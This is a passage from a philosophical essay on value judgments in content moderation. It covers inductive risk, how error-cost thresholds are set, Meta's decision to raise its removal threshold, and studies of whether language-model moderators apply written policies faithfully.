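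Gordon and colleagues then asked moderators from Discord and Reddit to compose juries for an imaginary platform. The 16 juries they could analyse contained 2.9 times the proportion of non-White people in the original data, and they changed an average of 13.6% of the ordinary classifier's decisions. The changes were concentrated on comments that the original annotators had disagreed about. Part of the change probably came from better predictions rather than the new composition, because the comparison replaced both the classifier and the jury.

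Version (c) of the separation claim, that an observer can trace every value judgment in the outcome to an authorised human, is easier to satisfy with a jury than with an unexamined majority. The platform can appoint someone to allot the seats, and Gordon and colleagues propose that it publish the jury's composition so that people can challenge it. The jurors' authority is more doubtful. They rated other comments for a research project and did not agree to decide what Veltans may say about themselves. A program predicted their opinions of this post, which they never saw.

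Gordon and colleagues also warn that platforms could use juries to avoid taking a position on policy and to escape blame for the results. The danger is greatest for questions that a policy team can answer. If the team believes that Veltans should be free to joke about being Veltan, it can write that into the rule, where users can read and dispute it. Reserving more jury seats for Veltans might produce the same verdict on this caption, but it would give later reviewers no new guidance.

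## Error costs and the threshold for action

However a platform combines its annotators' labels, a classifier trained on them will give many posts intermediate scores. It gives the Veltan caption a score of 0.7, and the platform has to decide whether that is high enough to delete the caption. Such decisions involve inductive risk, the risk of harm from accepting a conclusion that may be wrong. Many philosophers argue that deciding how much of this risk to take requires a value judgment. If they are right, enforcing even a rule with purely descriptive wording requires value judgments, because the evidence about a post is often incomplete.

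### How much evidence is enough

The American philosopher Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave the argument its best-known form. He thought that other people who found values in science had argued badly. They pointed out that scientists choose which problems to study and have likes and dislikes. A critic could answer that the choice of problem comes before the research, and that good researchers keep their dislikes out of it. Rudner looked for a value judgment inside the research itself:

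1. Scientists, as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. To accept a hypothesis, a scientist therefore has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.

Scientists therefore make value judgments as part of their scientific work. Rudner's example was that people would demand much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. He also wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project physicists had required that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked the question in that form.

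Each premise of Rudner's argument has a counterpart in moderation. An enforcement system classifies posts as violations or as permitted, but the evidence is seldom conclusive, because a caption may be ironic and a gun in a photograph may be a toy. Someone must therefore decide how much evidence justifies a deletion, and that depends on how bad it would be to delete a harmless post or leave up a harmful one. The argument fits moderation even better than it fits science. The philosopher Isaac Levi objected to Rudner that deciding what to believe differs from deciding how to act, and that an unsure scientist can suspend judgment. A platform can't avoid the decision by suspending judgment, because the post stays up in the meantime.

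Rudner meant that accepting a hypothesis cannot be justified without weighing the consequences, not that every scientist consciously weighs them. Similarly, an engineer may leave a threshold at the software's default of 0.5 without thinking about harm, but the platform can defend deleting posts at that threshold only if wrongly removing a post is about as bad as wrongly leaving one up. In Ward's terms, that value would justify the choice even though it didn't motivate anyone.

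This is a problem for version (b) of the separation claim, that applying a given rule needs no value judgment. Two reviewers may agree about the rule, the evidence and the probability of a violation, but decide differently because one of them objects more to silencing an innocent author. A rule could prevent this by stating how sure a reviewer has to be, as criminal law does when it requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Most content rules set no such standard and only list what users may not post.

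### Deriving the threshold

Suppose that wrongly removing a permitted post costs *a*, that wrongly leaving up a violation costs *b*, and that correct decisions cost nothing. Let *p* be the probability that a post is a violation. If the platform removes the post, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*a*. If it leaves the post up, the expected cost is *pb*. Removal is the cheaper option when

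(1 − *p*)*a* < *pb*, or *a* < *p*(*a* + *b*), or *p* > *a*/(*a* + *b*).

The threshold is therefore *a*/(*a* + *b*), and it depends only on the ratio of the two costs.

| Costs | Threshold | A caption with a probability of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| The two mistakes are equally bad (*a* = *b*) | 0.5 | Delete |
| Wrongful removal is four times as bad (*a* = 4*b*) | 0.8 | Leave up |
| A missed violation is four times as bad (*b* = 4*a*) | 0.2 | Delete |

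The formula can also be used to infer the relative costs of errors from a platform's threshold. A platform that deletes posts at 0.65 is acting as if a wrongful removal were a little less than twice as bad as a missed violation. At 0.9, it is acting as if a wrongful removal were nine times as bad. This holds even if nobody at the company has compared the two.

Many platforms can also pay for a human review. Suppose a review costs *c* and always gives the right answer. The platform should then leave a post up when *pb* is less than *c*, delete it when (1 − *p*)*a* is less than *c*, and otherwise send it to a reviewer. One version of the invented platform sends posts to reviewers when *p* reaches 0.6 and deletes them when it reaches 0.9. Those thresholds are consistent with costs of *c* = 6, *b* = 10 and *a* = 60, which make a wrongful removal six times as bad as a missed violation.

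Data about posts cannot determine the right ratio between the harm of wrongly deleting a post and the harm of wrongly leaving one up. Wrongly deleting a joke mostly harms its author, while leaving up a degrading post mostly harms the Veltans who read it, so choosing a ratio means weighing some people's interests against others'. The harm also varies from post to post, which a single threshold ignores. Deleting a strike slogan the day before a strike does more damage than deleting a remark that twelve people would have seen.

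### When most flagged posts are innocent

Suppose users publish a million posts, of which 1% are violations. A classifier flags 95% of the violations and wrongly flags 2% of the permitted posts.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Permitted posts | 19,800 | 970,200 | 990,000 |
| Total | 29,300 | 970,700 | 1,000,000 |

Only 9,500 of the 29,300 flagged posts, about 32%, are violations. The classifier rarely flags a permitted post, but there are 99 permitted posts for every violation, so it still flags more permitted posts than violations.

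If the platform knows only that the classifier flagged a post, the probability of a violation is 0.32. By the formula, deleting the post makes sense only if a missed violation is more than about 2.1 times as bad as a wrongful removal. If the two errors are equally bad, deleting every flagged post does more harm than deleting none.

The classifier's overall accuracy hides this. It classifies 98% of posts correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would classify 99% correctly. The philosopher Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, makes the same point about a model that classifies every patient as cancer-free. It is very accurate because most patients don't have cancer, but it is useless.

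Even the choice between two classifiers can depend on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose a second classifier catches only 80% of violations but wrongly flags only 0.5% of permitted posts. It misses 2,000 violations instead of 500, and wrongly flags 4,950 posts instead of 19,800. If the platform deletes whatever its classifier flags, it should keep the original only if a missed violation is at least 9.9 times as bad as a wrongful removal. Karaca concludes that the evidence alone does not determine which model is best, which is plainly correct in a case like this.

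### Reporting a probability and leaving the decision to others

The most promising defence of the separation claim comes from *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, a critique of Rudner by the philosopher Jeffrey (1956). Jeffrey agreed that accepting a hypothesis would involve a value judgment, and concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all, but should report how probable each one is and let other people act on those probabilities.

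Jeffrey's example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain active virus. A doctor wants to inject it into a child, and a vet into a pet monkey. The probability that the batch is safe may be high enough for the monkey but too low for the child, so a scientist who simply accepts or rejects the hypothesis that it is safe will serve one of them badly. By reporting only the probability, the scientist lets each of them weigh the consequences.

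The same classifier score can also inform several decisions. A probability of 0.7 may be high enough to justify showing the caption to fewer people, too low to justify deleting it, and far too low to justify closing the author's account. Meta's arrangement, in which one model predicts violations and a separate system chooses the action, follows Jeffrey's plan. Jeffrey remarked that a skater unsure of the ice cannot arrange to fall in only part way, whereas a gambler can adjust the stake. Like the gambler, a platform can reduce what it risks by demoting a doubtful post instead of deleting it.

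If Jeffrey is right, the classifier's part of the work needs no judgment about costs. Version (c) of the separation claim, that an observer can trace every value judgment to an authorised human, is then true as long as such a person sets the threshold. The system can even give advice without a judgment about costs, if the advice is conditional. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz has argued that scientists should make their recommendations in this form. For the caption, a program could use the formula and the probability of 0.7 to report that deletion is the better option if a wrongful removal is less than 2.3 times as bad as a missed violation.

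Whoever sets the threshold must also choose an attitude to risk, since the formula minimises the average loss and some people would rather avoid the worst outcome. Jeffrey discusses the statistician Abraham Wald's minimax rule, which selects the option whose worst result is least bad. A platform that considers missed violations worse than wrongful removals would delete everything if it applied this rule crudely to single posts. Jeffrey called minimax "the counsel of extreme conservatism or pessimism", but he accepted that maximum caution is sometimes wise. A platform might reasonably come close to it for suspected images of child abuse.

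Jeffrey did not think his proposal was fully satisfactory. It requires a good theory of how evidence makes hypotheses probable, and it looks nothing like ordinary science, in which textbooks state the laws of electrodynamics without attaching probabilities. He wrote that such difficulties might be fatal, but that they would not justify the view that scientists accept hypotheses. Classifiers avoid the second difficulty because they ordinarily produce a number for each post.

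### Judgments that come before the probability

Rudner had foreseen this defence. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.7 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.7, and that accepting hypotheses requires value judgments. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either. Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, replies that this answer starts a regress. If the scientist only gives a probability that the probability is 0.7, that second figure needs a probability too, and so on until the scientist accepts something.

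In practice the regress is short. A researcher can estimate the probability that a hypothesis is true, that the sample was representative, and that the measurements were sound, and then stop. The last figure is still an estimate, and the researcher doesn't have to treat it as certain. This is even clearer for a classifier, which can output a score of 0.7 without accepting any hypothesis.

However, a platform that relies on the classifier has accepted that its scores are accurate enough to use. Suppose engineers collect 200 posts with scores of about 0.7, and reviewers find that 124 of them, or 62%, are violations. Somebody has to decide whether 62% is close enough to 70% to keep using the scores. A careful person would be stricter about a classifier that closes accounts than about one that only ranks posts for review. Rudner's fourth premise therefore applies to the classifier as a whole,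 but the platform can appoint someone to make this judgment before the system acts on any post.

Daniel Steel's objection is harder to answer. He argues, in a passage Karaca quotes, that probabilities depend on data, background knowledge and probability models that somebody has already accepted, so inductive risk arises before there is any probability to report. Douglas had given the example of pathologists examining liver tissue from rats exposed to dioxin. Some growths are borderline, and a pathologist who counts them all as cancer makes dioxin look more dangerous than one who counts none.

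Annotators also have to choose which mistakes to risk. Suppose that among 100 similar posts, 40 are clear violations, 40 are clearly permitted and 20 are doubtful. If the guidelines tell annotators to treat doubtful posts as violations, a classifier will learn to give posts like these a probability of violation of about 0.6. If the guidelines tell them to treat doubtful posts as permitted, it will learn about 0.4. With a threshold of 0.5, the platform deletes all such posts under the first rule and none under the second. The person who sets the threshold may believe that the probability is a neutral fact, but it depends on which mistakes whoever wrote the guidelines chose to risk.

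Jeffrey's defenders can answer that annotators should mark doubtful posts as doubtful. The classifier could then output a probability range of 0.4 to 0.6, and an authorised person could decide what to do with posts in that range. This is a good answer, but it requires companies to preserve doubts that they usually remove when they reduce each post to a single label, and it works only for doubts that annotators notice.

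### Costs inside the training

Karaca argues that error costs affect a classifier before anyone sets a threshold. Training adjusts the classifier's internal numbers to minimize the total penalty for mistakes, and in cost-sensitive training, engineers assign different penalties to different mistakes. For example, a bank eager to lend can penalize rejecting a reliable customer more than accepting an unreliable one, while a cautious bank can do the reverse. The two banks will get different models from the same data, and Karaca argues that engineers must make social value judgments to choose the penalties.

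In Karaca's example, the bank's model returns only "accept" or "reject". Jeffrey would object to that design because, without a probability, nobody else can apply different costs. Engineers can instead penalize both kinds of error equally while training a model to estimate probabilities, then apply the costs when they set the threshold. Karaca has therefore shown that costs can and often do enter the training, but not that they must.

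When costs do enter the training, they can mislead the person who sets the threshold. Suppose 30% of a certain kind of post are violations, and engineers train a classifier with a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities but count each violation three times. For these posts, an ideal classifier will learn a score of

(3 × 0.3) / (3 × 0.3 + 0.7) = 0.9 / 1.6 ≈ 0.56.

A policy director who considers the two mistakes equally bad sets the threshold at 0.5, and the platform deletes posts scored at 0.56, even though 70% of them are permitted. If the director lowers the threshold because missed violations seem worse, the system gives them extra weight twice. An engineer who knows about the weighting used in training can convert the 0.56 back to a 0.3 probability of violation. The director can therefore keep the value judgment, but only if somebody records what the training did and tells the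 director.

Penalizing all mistakes equally is still a choice, since, as Sterkenburg points out, the evidence does not require engineers to do so. A model of limited size cannot be equally good at everything, and the penalty influences which posts it learns to classify well.

### What the probability is a probability of

Karaca argues that social values play no part in measuring how well a model's predictions match the labels in a set of test data. Choosing the data may involve values, but comparing predictions with labels only requires counting. This is convincing for a bank's lending model, whose labels record whether people repaid their loans. But harassment labels record somebody's judgment, so a good match shows that the classifier agrees with the people who labelled the data.

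Meta measures its precision, the share of its enforcement actions that were correct, against labels of this kind. Meta says that two people may review a sampled item, and a third breaks the tie if they disagree. It also says that these reviewers sometimes make mistakes, which assumes that there is a right answer. There usually is one for a nude photograph, but two reviewers might disagree about the Veltan caption because they have different ideas of what respect requires, and the third then casts the deciding vote.

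A score of 0.7 for harassment could thus mean at least three things:

- Seven out of ten reviewers would call this post harassment.
- Out of ten posts like this, the company's procedure would label seven as harassment.
- There is a 70% chance that the post really is harassment.

The review procedure can change how often a post is labeled harassment, even when nobody makes a mistake and the reviewers' opinions stay the same. If each reviewer has a 70% chance of finding harassment and they decide independently, two reviewers and a tiebreaker will apply the label about 78% of the time. A majority vote of a hundred reviewers would apply it almost 100% of the time.

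The threshold formula requires the third meaning because it weighs the cost of wrongly removing a post against the cost of wrongly leaving it up. If seven of ten reviewers would remove a post and three would leave it up because they hold different views of harassment, deleting it at a threshold of 0.5 amounts to majority rule. Hiring more reviewers will not reduce the uncertainty, since the split will stay at about seven to three. Someone has to decide whose view makes a removal wrongful before anyone can estimate the cost of a wrongful removal.

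A company can avoid part of this difficulty by defining a violation as any post its policy team would decide to remove after full discussion. The probability of a violation is then an ordinary probability about people's behaviour, so the formula applies, and the team makes the value judgments. For this to work, the company has to check its labels against the team's decisions, and the team needs a settled view of posts like the one in question.

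### Could an algorithm be value-free in principle?

Johnson argues in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* that even a superhuman engineer with no selfish motives could not build a value-free learning algorithm. A finite set of examples never determines what to predict about a new one, so every algorithm needs additional assumptions. Defenders of value-free science allow only assumptions that help find the truth, such as a preference for accurate, simple or consistent theories. Drawing on Longino, Johnson argues that nobody can cleanly separate such preferences from social values.

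One of Johnson's examples is the sleeping pill Ambien. Its clinical trials did not account for average differences in metabolism between men and women, and the recommended dose was the same for both. Twenty years later, researchers found that doctors were prescribing women nearly twice the appropriate dose. A single dose was simpler, but it reflected researchers' habit of treating the male body as the standard. A classifier that gives a slur the same meaning whoever uses it is similarly simpler, but it harms groups that have reclaimed the word.

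Sterkenburg considers this argument too quick. When evidence does not settle a question, social values do not have to settle it, since engineers may rely on other beliefs about the world. He examines a 1989 program that learned to read handwritten digits. Its designers knew that a feature detector useful in one part of an image is likely to be useful elsewhere, and they built that knowledge into the network to make the program more accurate, which is a reason concerned with truth. But Sterkenburg also finds choices with other motives. The designers measured errors in a way that suited their training method, because counting wrong answers would have made the calculation intractable. He concludes that such choices are inevitable in practice, but leaves open whether to group mathematical convenience with ethical and social values.

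An engineer who picks an error measure because it is convenient has not judged how people should treat Veltans, though the choice may affect which jokes the classifier misreads. It would be a stretch to say that the engineer's morality has entered enforcement. But if tests show that the measure produces more mistakes about Veltans and the company keeps it anyway, the company has made a value judgment, and version (c) requires someone with authority to have made it.

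Johnson also uses Rudner's argument, which Sterkenburg describes as generally considered the strongest of its kind but deliberately leaves aside. For a program that recognises human shapes, 75% accuracy can be good enough if it only switches on office lights, but it has to be nearly perfect if it steers a car. Johnson discusses COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely defendants are to reoffend. Journalists found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals almost twice as often as White ones. Computer scientists then showed that several reasonable measures of fairness generally cannot all be satisfied at once.

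The same conflict can arise in moderation. Suppose a platform checks 10,000 posts in each of two languages, and 1,000 of the posts in one language are violations but only 100 in the other. In both languages, the classifier catches 80% of the violations, and 80% of the posts it flags are violations. It will wrongly flag 200 of the 9,000 permitted posts in the first language and 20 of the 9,900 in the second. A permitted post in the first language is therefore eleven times as likely to be taken down. The ratio of *a* to *b* does not determine whether this is acceptable, because it measures how bad mistakes are, not who suffers them.

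In reply to Jeffrey, Johnson allows that a program that only calculated probabilities from fixed evidence might be free of values, although the argument about simplicity would still apply to its design. But this would exempt few programs, because most of those in use also classify people or things. A moderation system as a whole does too, but a company could still build the part that calculates probabilities separately from the part that classifies, and give the classifying to someone who is accountable for it.

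### Meta raises its threshold

On 7 January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg promised that Meta's filters would require "much higher confidence" before removing content. In terms of the formula, he judged wrongful removals to be worse, relative to missed violations, than the old thresholds implied. He made this judgment openly but gave no number, so other people had to turn "much higher" into thresholds for hate speech, nudity and everything else. In doing so, they decided how much worse each kind of wrongful removal was.

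Wrongful removals fell quickly. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reports a drop of more than 75% in enforcement mistakes in the United States, after a drop of half in the previous report. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* says the first report after the announcement also showed increases on Facebook in violent content and in bullying and harassment, though from levels well below 1%. Meta said the prevalence of rule-breaking content, which it measures by how often people view it, was largely unchanged in most other areas.

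A higher threshold should produce this pattern, but the figures do not isolate its effect, because Meta relaxed its rules on hateful conduct at the same time. Posts that the new rules allow no longer count as violations, however much they hurt the people they describe. Prevalence can therefore stay level while users see more of what the old rules prohibited.

Later in 2025 Meta began to publish worldwide figures. Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes* listed more than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter, with precision above 90% and 87% respectively. Meta emphasised that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. Both measures are correct, but a user who has just lost a post will probably find it more relevant that up to a tenth of Facebook's removals were mistakes.

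Measured prevalence rose again that quarter for nudity and violent content on both services, and for bullying and harassment on Facebook. Social Media Today interpreted the rise as a result of removing less content. In its report, as quoted by The Post Millennial, Meta attributed the rise largely to new training and procedures for reviewers, which had changed how they labelled the samples. If Meta is right, much of the apparent increase in harassment came from a change in what reviewers called harassment. Meta can measure the effect of its threshold only by relying on the same kind of judgment that its classifiers try to predict.

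Wrongful removals more than doubled in the fourth quarter, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), while the rate of mistakes otherwise held steady. If that rate is the share of removals that were wrong, Meta must have removed about twice as much content. By the middle of 2026, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, and described prevalence as broadly consistent.

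The classifier in the example with a million posts could reach 91% precision by cutting its wrongful flags from 19,800 to about 940 while still catching 95% of violations. It could also reach 91% by flagging only the 1,000 most obvious posts, of which 910 were violations, and missing the other 9,090 violations. Precision is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show how many violations were missed. It also doesn't show the threshold for removal, because it averages over every removal, including posts the classifier scored as almost certain violations.

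Judging whether Zuckerberg chose well requires knowing how many more violations stayed up for each wrongful removal the company avoided. If Meta missed one more violation for every nine wrongful removals it avoided, the change would be an improvement unless a missed violation is more than nine times as bad as a wrongful removal. The published percentages do not include that number, and Meta has not said how many wrongful removals it considers as bad as one missed violation.

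## Language models that apply a written policy

A platform that changes a rule usually has to retrain its classifier. If the invented platform decided that Veltans may joke about themselves, annotators would have to relabel thousands of posts before the classifier could learn the exception. A language model can instead take the rule as part of its input. The platform sends it the policy and the caption about the street cleaners, and asks whether the caption breaks the policy and why. The model hasn't trained on this policy, but it has learned to follow written instructions in general, so the policy team can change the rule by adding a sentence.

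OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, works this way, and developers can use or ignore its conclusions. OpenAI checks its own products with a similar internal tool, Safety Reasoner. When OpenAI launches a new model, it often starts with a strict policy and revises the text as it learns more about the risks, which is quicker than retraining a classifier. The method takes a lot of computing power, as much as 16% of the total in some launches.

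In March 2026 OpenAI also published ready-made teen safety policies, written as prompts for the model (*Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*, 2026). Developers who choose one of these policies are adopting OpenAI's decision about what to protect teenagers from.

Some newer systems leave out the written reasons to save time. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) describes a "decision model" that reads a policy and returns scores between 0 and 1 for several categories at once. The platform can then set its own threshold, as Jeffrey's proposal for scientists requires. In the setup that Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* describes, gpt-oss-safeguard instead ends each reply with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE". Unless the policy specifies how sure the model should be before it reports a violation,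 the model's training determines that threshold.

These systems come closer than any before them to separating enforcement from value judgment in practice. Humans write the policy, the same program applies whatever policy it receives, and the verdicts change when the text changes. But this shows only that the text has some influence. A reviewer who mostly follows the manual may still be harsher on Veltans than on other people. Researchers can test how much the text determines the verdicts by giving the same policy to different models, or by giving one model different policies for the same post.

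OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test of the second kind. The model received several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if it was right under all of them. The larger version succeeded 46.3% of the time, compared with 32.5% for the model OpenAI had developed it from and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner. Accuracy on each policy would be higher, at about 86% for the larger version if there were five policies and its mistakes were independent. The model's written reasons are harder to rely on, because OpenAI warns that they may not reflect the policy the model was asked to interpret. If the model removes the Veltan caption and cites the rule on menial work, it may not have reached its verdict by applying that rule.

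### Training on policies that contradict each other

In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) set out to build a model that follows only the text of the policy it is given. Their training data repeat the same posts many times, each time with a different policy and the label that policy requires. One hate speech policy bans even subtle slights against many groups, while another bans only violent threats against a few. A post that mocks Veltans breaks the first policy but not the second, so a model that has only learned to recognise hateful posts will get one of the two labels wrong. Chakrabarti and colleagues say this training prevents the model from absorbing "any coherent set of values". In effect, they were trying to make version (a) of the separation claim true by design.

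The method requires policies that leave very little room for interpretation, which the researchers wrote as follows:

1. They drafted a policy and had a language model rewrite it in different words with the same meaning.
2. A second program labelled a collection of posts under both wordings.
3. The researchers examined the posts that received different labels, since these showed where the policy was ambiguous.
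4. They revised the policy and repeated the process until the two wordings produced nearly the same labels.

The finished model, which has 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), did well on policies and posts that were not in its training data. Its F1 score for hate speech was 0.91, compared with 0.87 for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision with recall, the share of real violations that a system catches. The model scored lowest on harassment, at 0.73, although GPT-4o scored only 0.30. Chakrabarti and colleagues don't know whether this is because harassment is inherently difficult or because their data were inconsistent.

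This is good evidence that a model can apply a policy without moral views of its own, provided people hardly ever disagree about how the policy applies. The researchers wanted readers working separately to reach the same verdicts almost every time, so they avoided rules that depend on an author's intentions or on whether a claim is true. They give "prohibit offensive content about protected groups" as an example of a rule that is too vague, and a ban on posts that "degrade" people would fail for the same reason. Most of the value judgments were therefore made when the policy was written, though people still had to use their "expert discretion" to label the remaining edge cases.

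Zentropi, where Chakrabarti and Willner work, has since improved the method. According to Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026), the latest model scores 0.766 on the company's own benchmark of how well models follow the criteria they are given, up from 0.634 for its predecessor.

### One policy, several models

Real policies are more complicated. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* gave a range of models the moderation policy of Bluesky, a social network. The full policy had 177 rules and about 3,000 words. It contained definitions of each label, the principles behind them, and detailed rules with exceptions. Bluesky does not publish the detailed rules its human moderators use, so the researchers used those of Hive, the outside service that automates some of Bluesky's labels.

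The models judged 4,000 posts. A quarter were random, a quarter were posts that Bluesky had labelled as harmful, a quarter closely resembled the labelled posts but had no label, and the rest came from verified organisations such as news outlets. Two of the researchers labelled every post independently and a third settled their disagreements. The table shows how well four of the models, and Bluesky's own system, matched the researchers' labels on the random posts.

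| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 (Google) | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| gemma4 (Google, open weights) | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| qwen3.5 (Alibaba, open weights) | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's own system | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Fewer than 30 of the random posts were violations, so small differences between the scores mean little. Gemini 3.5 and gemma4 caught the same share of violations, and the gap between their scores comes from about ten harmless posts that gemma4 flagged and Gemini 3.5 did not. The effect of the policy text is clearer. Given only the label definitions, the models flagged far more posts than the human annotators did, and adding the detailed rules roughly halved the number they flagged. The wording of a policy therefore has much of the effect on enforcement that the separation claim says it has.

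On the posts that Bluesky had labelled, gemma4 and qwen3.5 usually agreed, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, but their disagreements followed a pattern. qwen3.5 often classified adult material as "porn" that gemma4 had classified as "sexual" or "figurative" (a label for drawings and other art). gemma4 also labelled some posts rude that qwen3.5 labelled safe.

Both models had to quote the parts of the policy that supported their decisions. Each cited about half of the 177 rules, and about 40% of the rules were never cited. When the models reached the same decision, they cited much the same rules, with a correlation of 0.82 between how often each model cited each rule. When they disagreed, the correlation fell to 0.58. One disputed post crudely insulted Christ and then the reader. gemma4 labelled it "intolerance" as an attack on Christians, while qwen3.5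 labelled it "rude" because of its language. In the disputes over rudeness, gemma4 tended to cite the definition, while qwen3.5 tended to cite the exceptions.

Two of the researchers then judged which model had made the better decision and which had better support for its decision in the policy. They could choose either model, both or neither. Overall, they preferred gemma4's support in 51% of the disagreements. The other 49% includes the cases where they chose both or neither, so they preferred qwen3.5's support less often. The results varied widely with the labels in dispute. When the models disagreed about "sexual" and "porn", the researchers preferred gemma4's support 79% of the time. When the models disagreed about whether a post was rude or safe, the two researchers agreed with each other about the better support in 60% of cases, and about the better decision in only 40%.

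The judges' agreement across all the disputes was 0.27 for decisions and 0.25 for support, whereas the annotators who labelled the whole collection had reached 0.81. People who had studied the policy agreed about most posts, but not about the ones that divided the models. Some of these disputes are about where one kind of adult material ends and another begins, which needn't involve values. Others are about whether an exception excuses a rude post, and to decide that, a reader has to weigh what the exception protects against the harm of the insult. The policy didn't settle these cases, so the answer a platform enforced would depend on whether it installed gemma4 or qwen3.5.

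### One post, several policies

If a model follows the policy, its verdict on a post should change when the relevant rule changes and stay the same when it doesn't. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, tested this with three criteria. Appearance concerns offensive words, intention concerns whether the post's author endorses harm, and demonstration concerns whether the text shows how to cause it.

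Existing datasets don't have separate labels for these criteria, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 rate each text from 0 to 10 on six features and calculated the labels from the ratings. For example, the post "Somebody should teach the Veltans a lesson tonight" might score 1 for offensive words, 8 for a harmful theme, 7 for approval of harm, 0 for neutrality, 1 for step-by-step instructions and 1 for vivid detail.

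| Criterion | A text is unsafe if | The Veltan post |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Offensive words score above 2 | Safe |
| Intention | Harmful theme and approval both score above 3, and approval exceeds neutrality by more than 2 | Unsafe |
| Demonstration | Harmful theme scores above 3, and either instructions or vivid detail score above 4 | Safe |

A model that reacts only to how harmful the post seems overall will give the same answer three times, and at least one answer will be wrong.

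Four models judged texts from four datasets under each criterion separately. The most revealing results come from texts that were unsafe under one criterion and safe under another, where a model had to get both verdicts right. Flipping a coin for each verdict would succeed 25% of the time. When the intention and demonstration criteria required different verdicts, the best score was 53%, by GPT-5.2 on a dataset from OpenAI. On a dataset of conversations with chatbots, all four models scored between 6% and 17%. For example, one text asked how to kill someone and get away with it. Llama 3.1 marked it unsafe under both criteria, although it contains no instructions.

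The calculated labels are questionable, since someone had to choose the features and the cut-offs. Zhang and colleagues asked five people to label 200 of the texts. Their majority vote matched the calculated labels 84% of the time for intention and 98% for demonstration. Errors in the labels can explain some of the models' failures, but they can hardly explain scores as low as 6%.

It is less clear why the models failed. They may apply a general sense of what is harmful, whatever criterion they are given. That would explain why they flagged many mild, joking or quoted words under the appearance criterion. It fits less well with the results on a dataset of online comments, where Gemini 2.5 Pro caught only 25% of the texts that were unsafe by intention. A model that simply reacted to harm should have flagged more. Gemini may have missed hostility that the commenter did not state openly.

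*LPG* (2026) supports the first explanation more directly, reporting that models reasoning freely about a policy tend to skim it and fall back on the ideas of safety they learned in training. *GMP* had similarly found that models struggle with rules that contradict their earlier training. The problem seems to be worse in models that developers have trained to enforce one policy. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), a version of Meta's Llama Guard scored 100 under one of five policies and 0 under three of the others. In the Bluesky study, giving a later Llama Guard the Bluesky policy raised its F1 score on random posts from 0.14 to 0.24, but the general-purpose model that Meta built it from scored 0.44.

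Reclaimed slurs are a good test of whether an extra sentence can correct this. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) gave eight language models the 300 posts that community members had labelled for *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*. In one condition, they added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the instructions. Several models then agreed more with the community members' labels, but two agreed less. The explanations changed more consistently than the verdicts. Models given the definitions repeated words from them when explaining either verdict, and used words from the definition of reclaimed use even when explaining why a post was derogatory.

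ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, improved the most. When Chance and Chang added a statement to its policy that reclaimed language is not a violation, its F1 score rose from 0.45 to 0.64. The average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so the statement partly worked as intended and partly made the model more lenient overall. If the invented platform added "Veltans may joke about themselves" to its policy, it would have to check whether the model had also begun to allow jokes by people who despise Veltans.

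Chance and Chang conclude that whether a platform suppresses a reclaimed post depends less on its stated policy than on which vendor's system it uses. Their evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks. The annotators assumed that the author belonged to the group, but the task as the researchers describe it didn't give the models that information. Labeling a post derogatory may have been reasonable without knowing who wrote it. The systems were also several generations old by the time of the audit. But the Bluesky study, which used much newer models and a full policy, also found differences between vendors.

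### Models that are more literal than people

If models fall back on their training when a rule conflicts with it, they are less faithful to the text than a platform would want, but an experiment on judging suggests that they can also be more faithful to it than people are. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that researchers had earlier given to American federal judges. The experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision agreed with earlier rulings (precedent). GPT-4o's decisions depended strongly on precedent and hardly at all on sympathy. Law students had responded in the same way, but the judges had done the opposite. Posner and Saran, who call GPT-4o "a formalist judge", tried several prompts to make it decide more like the human judges, but none worked.

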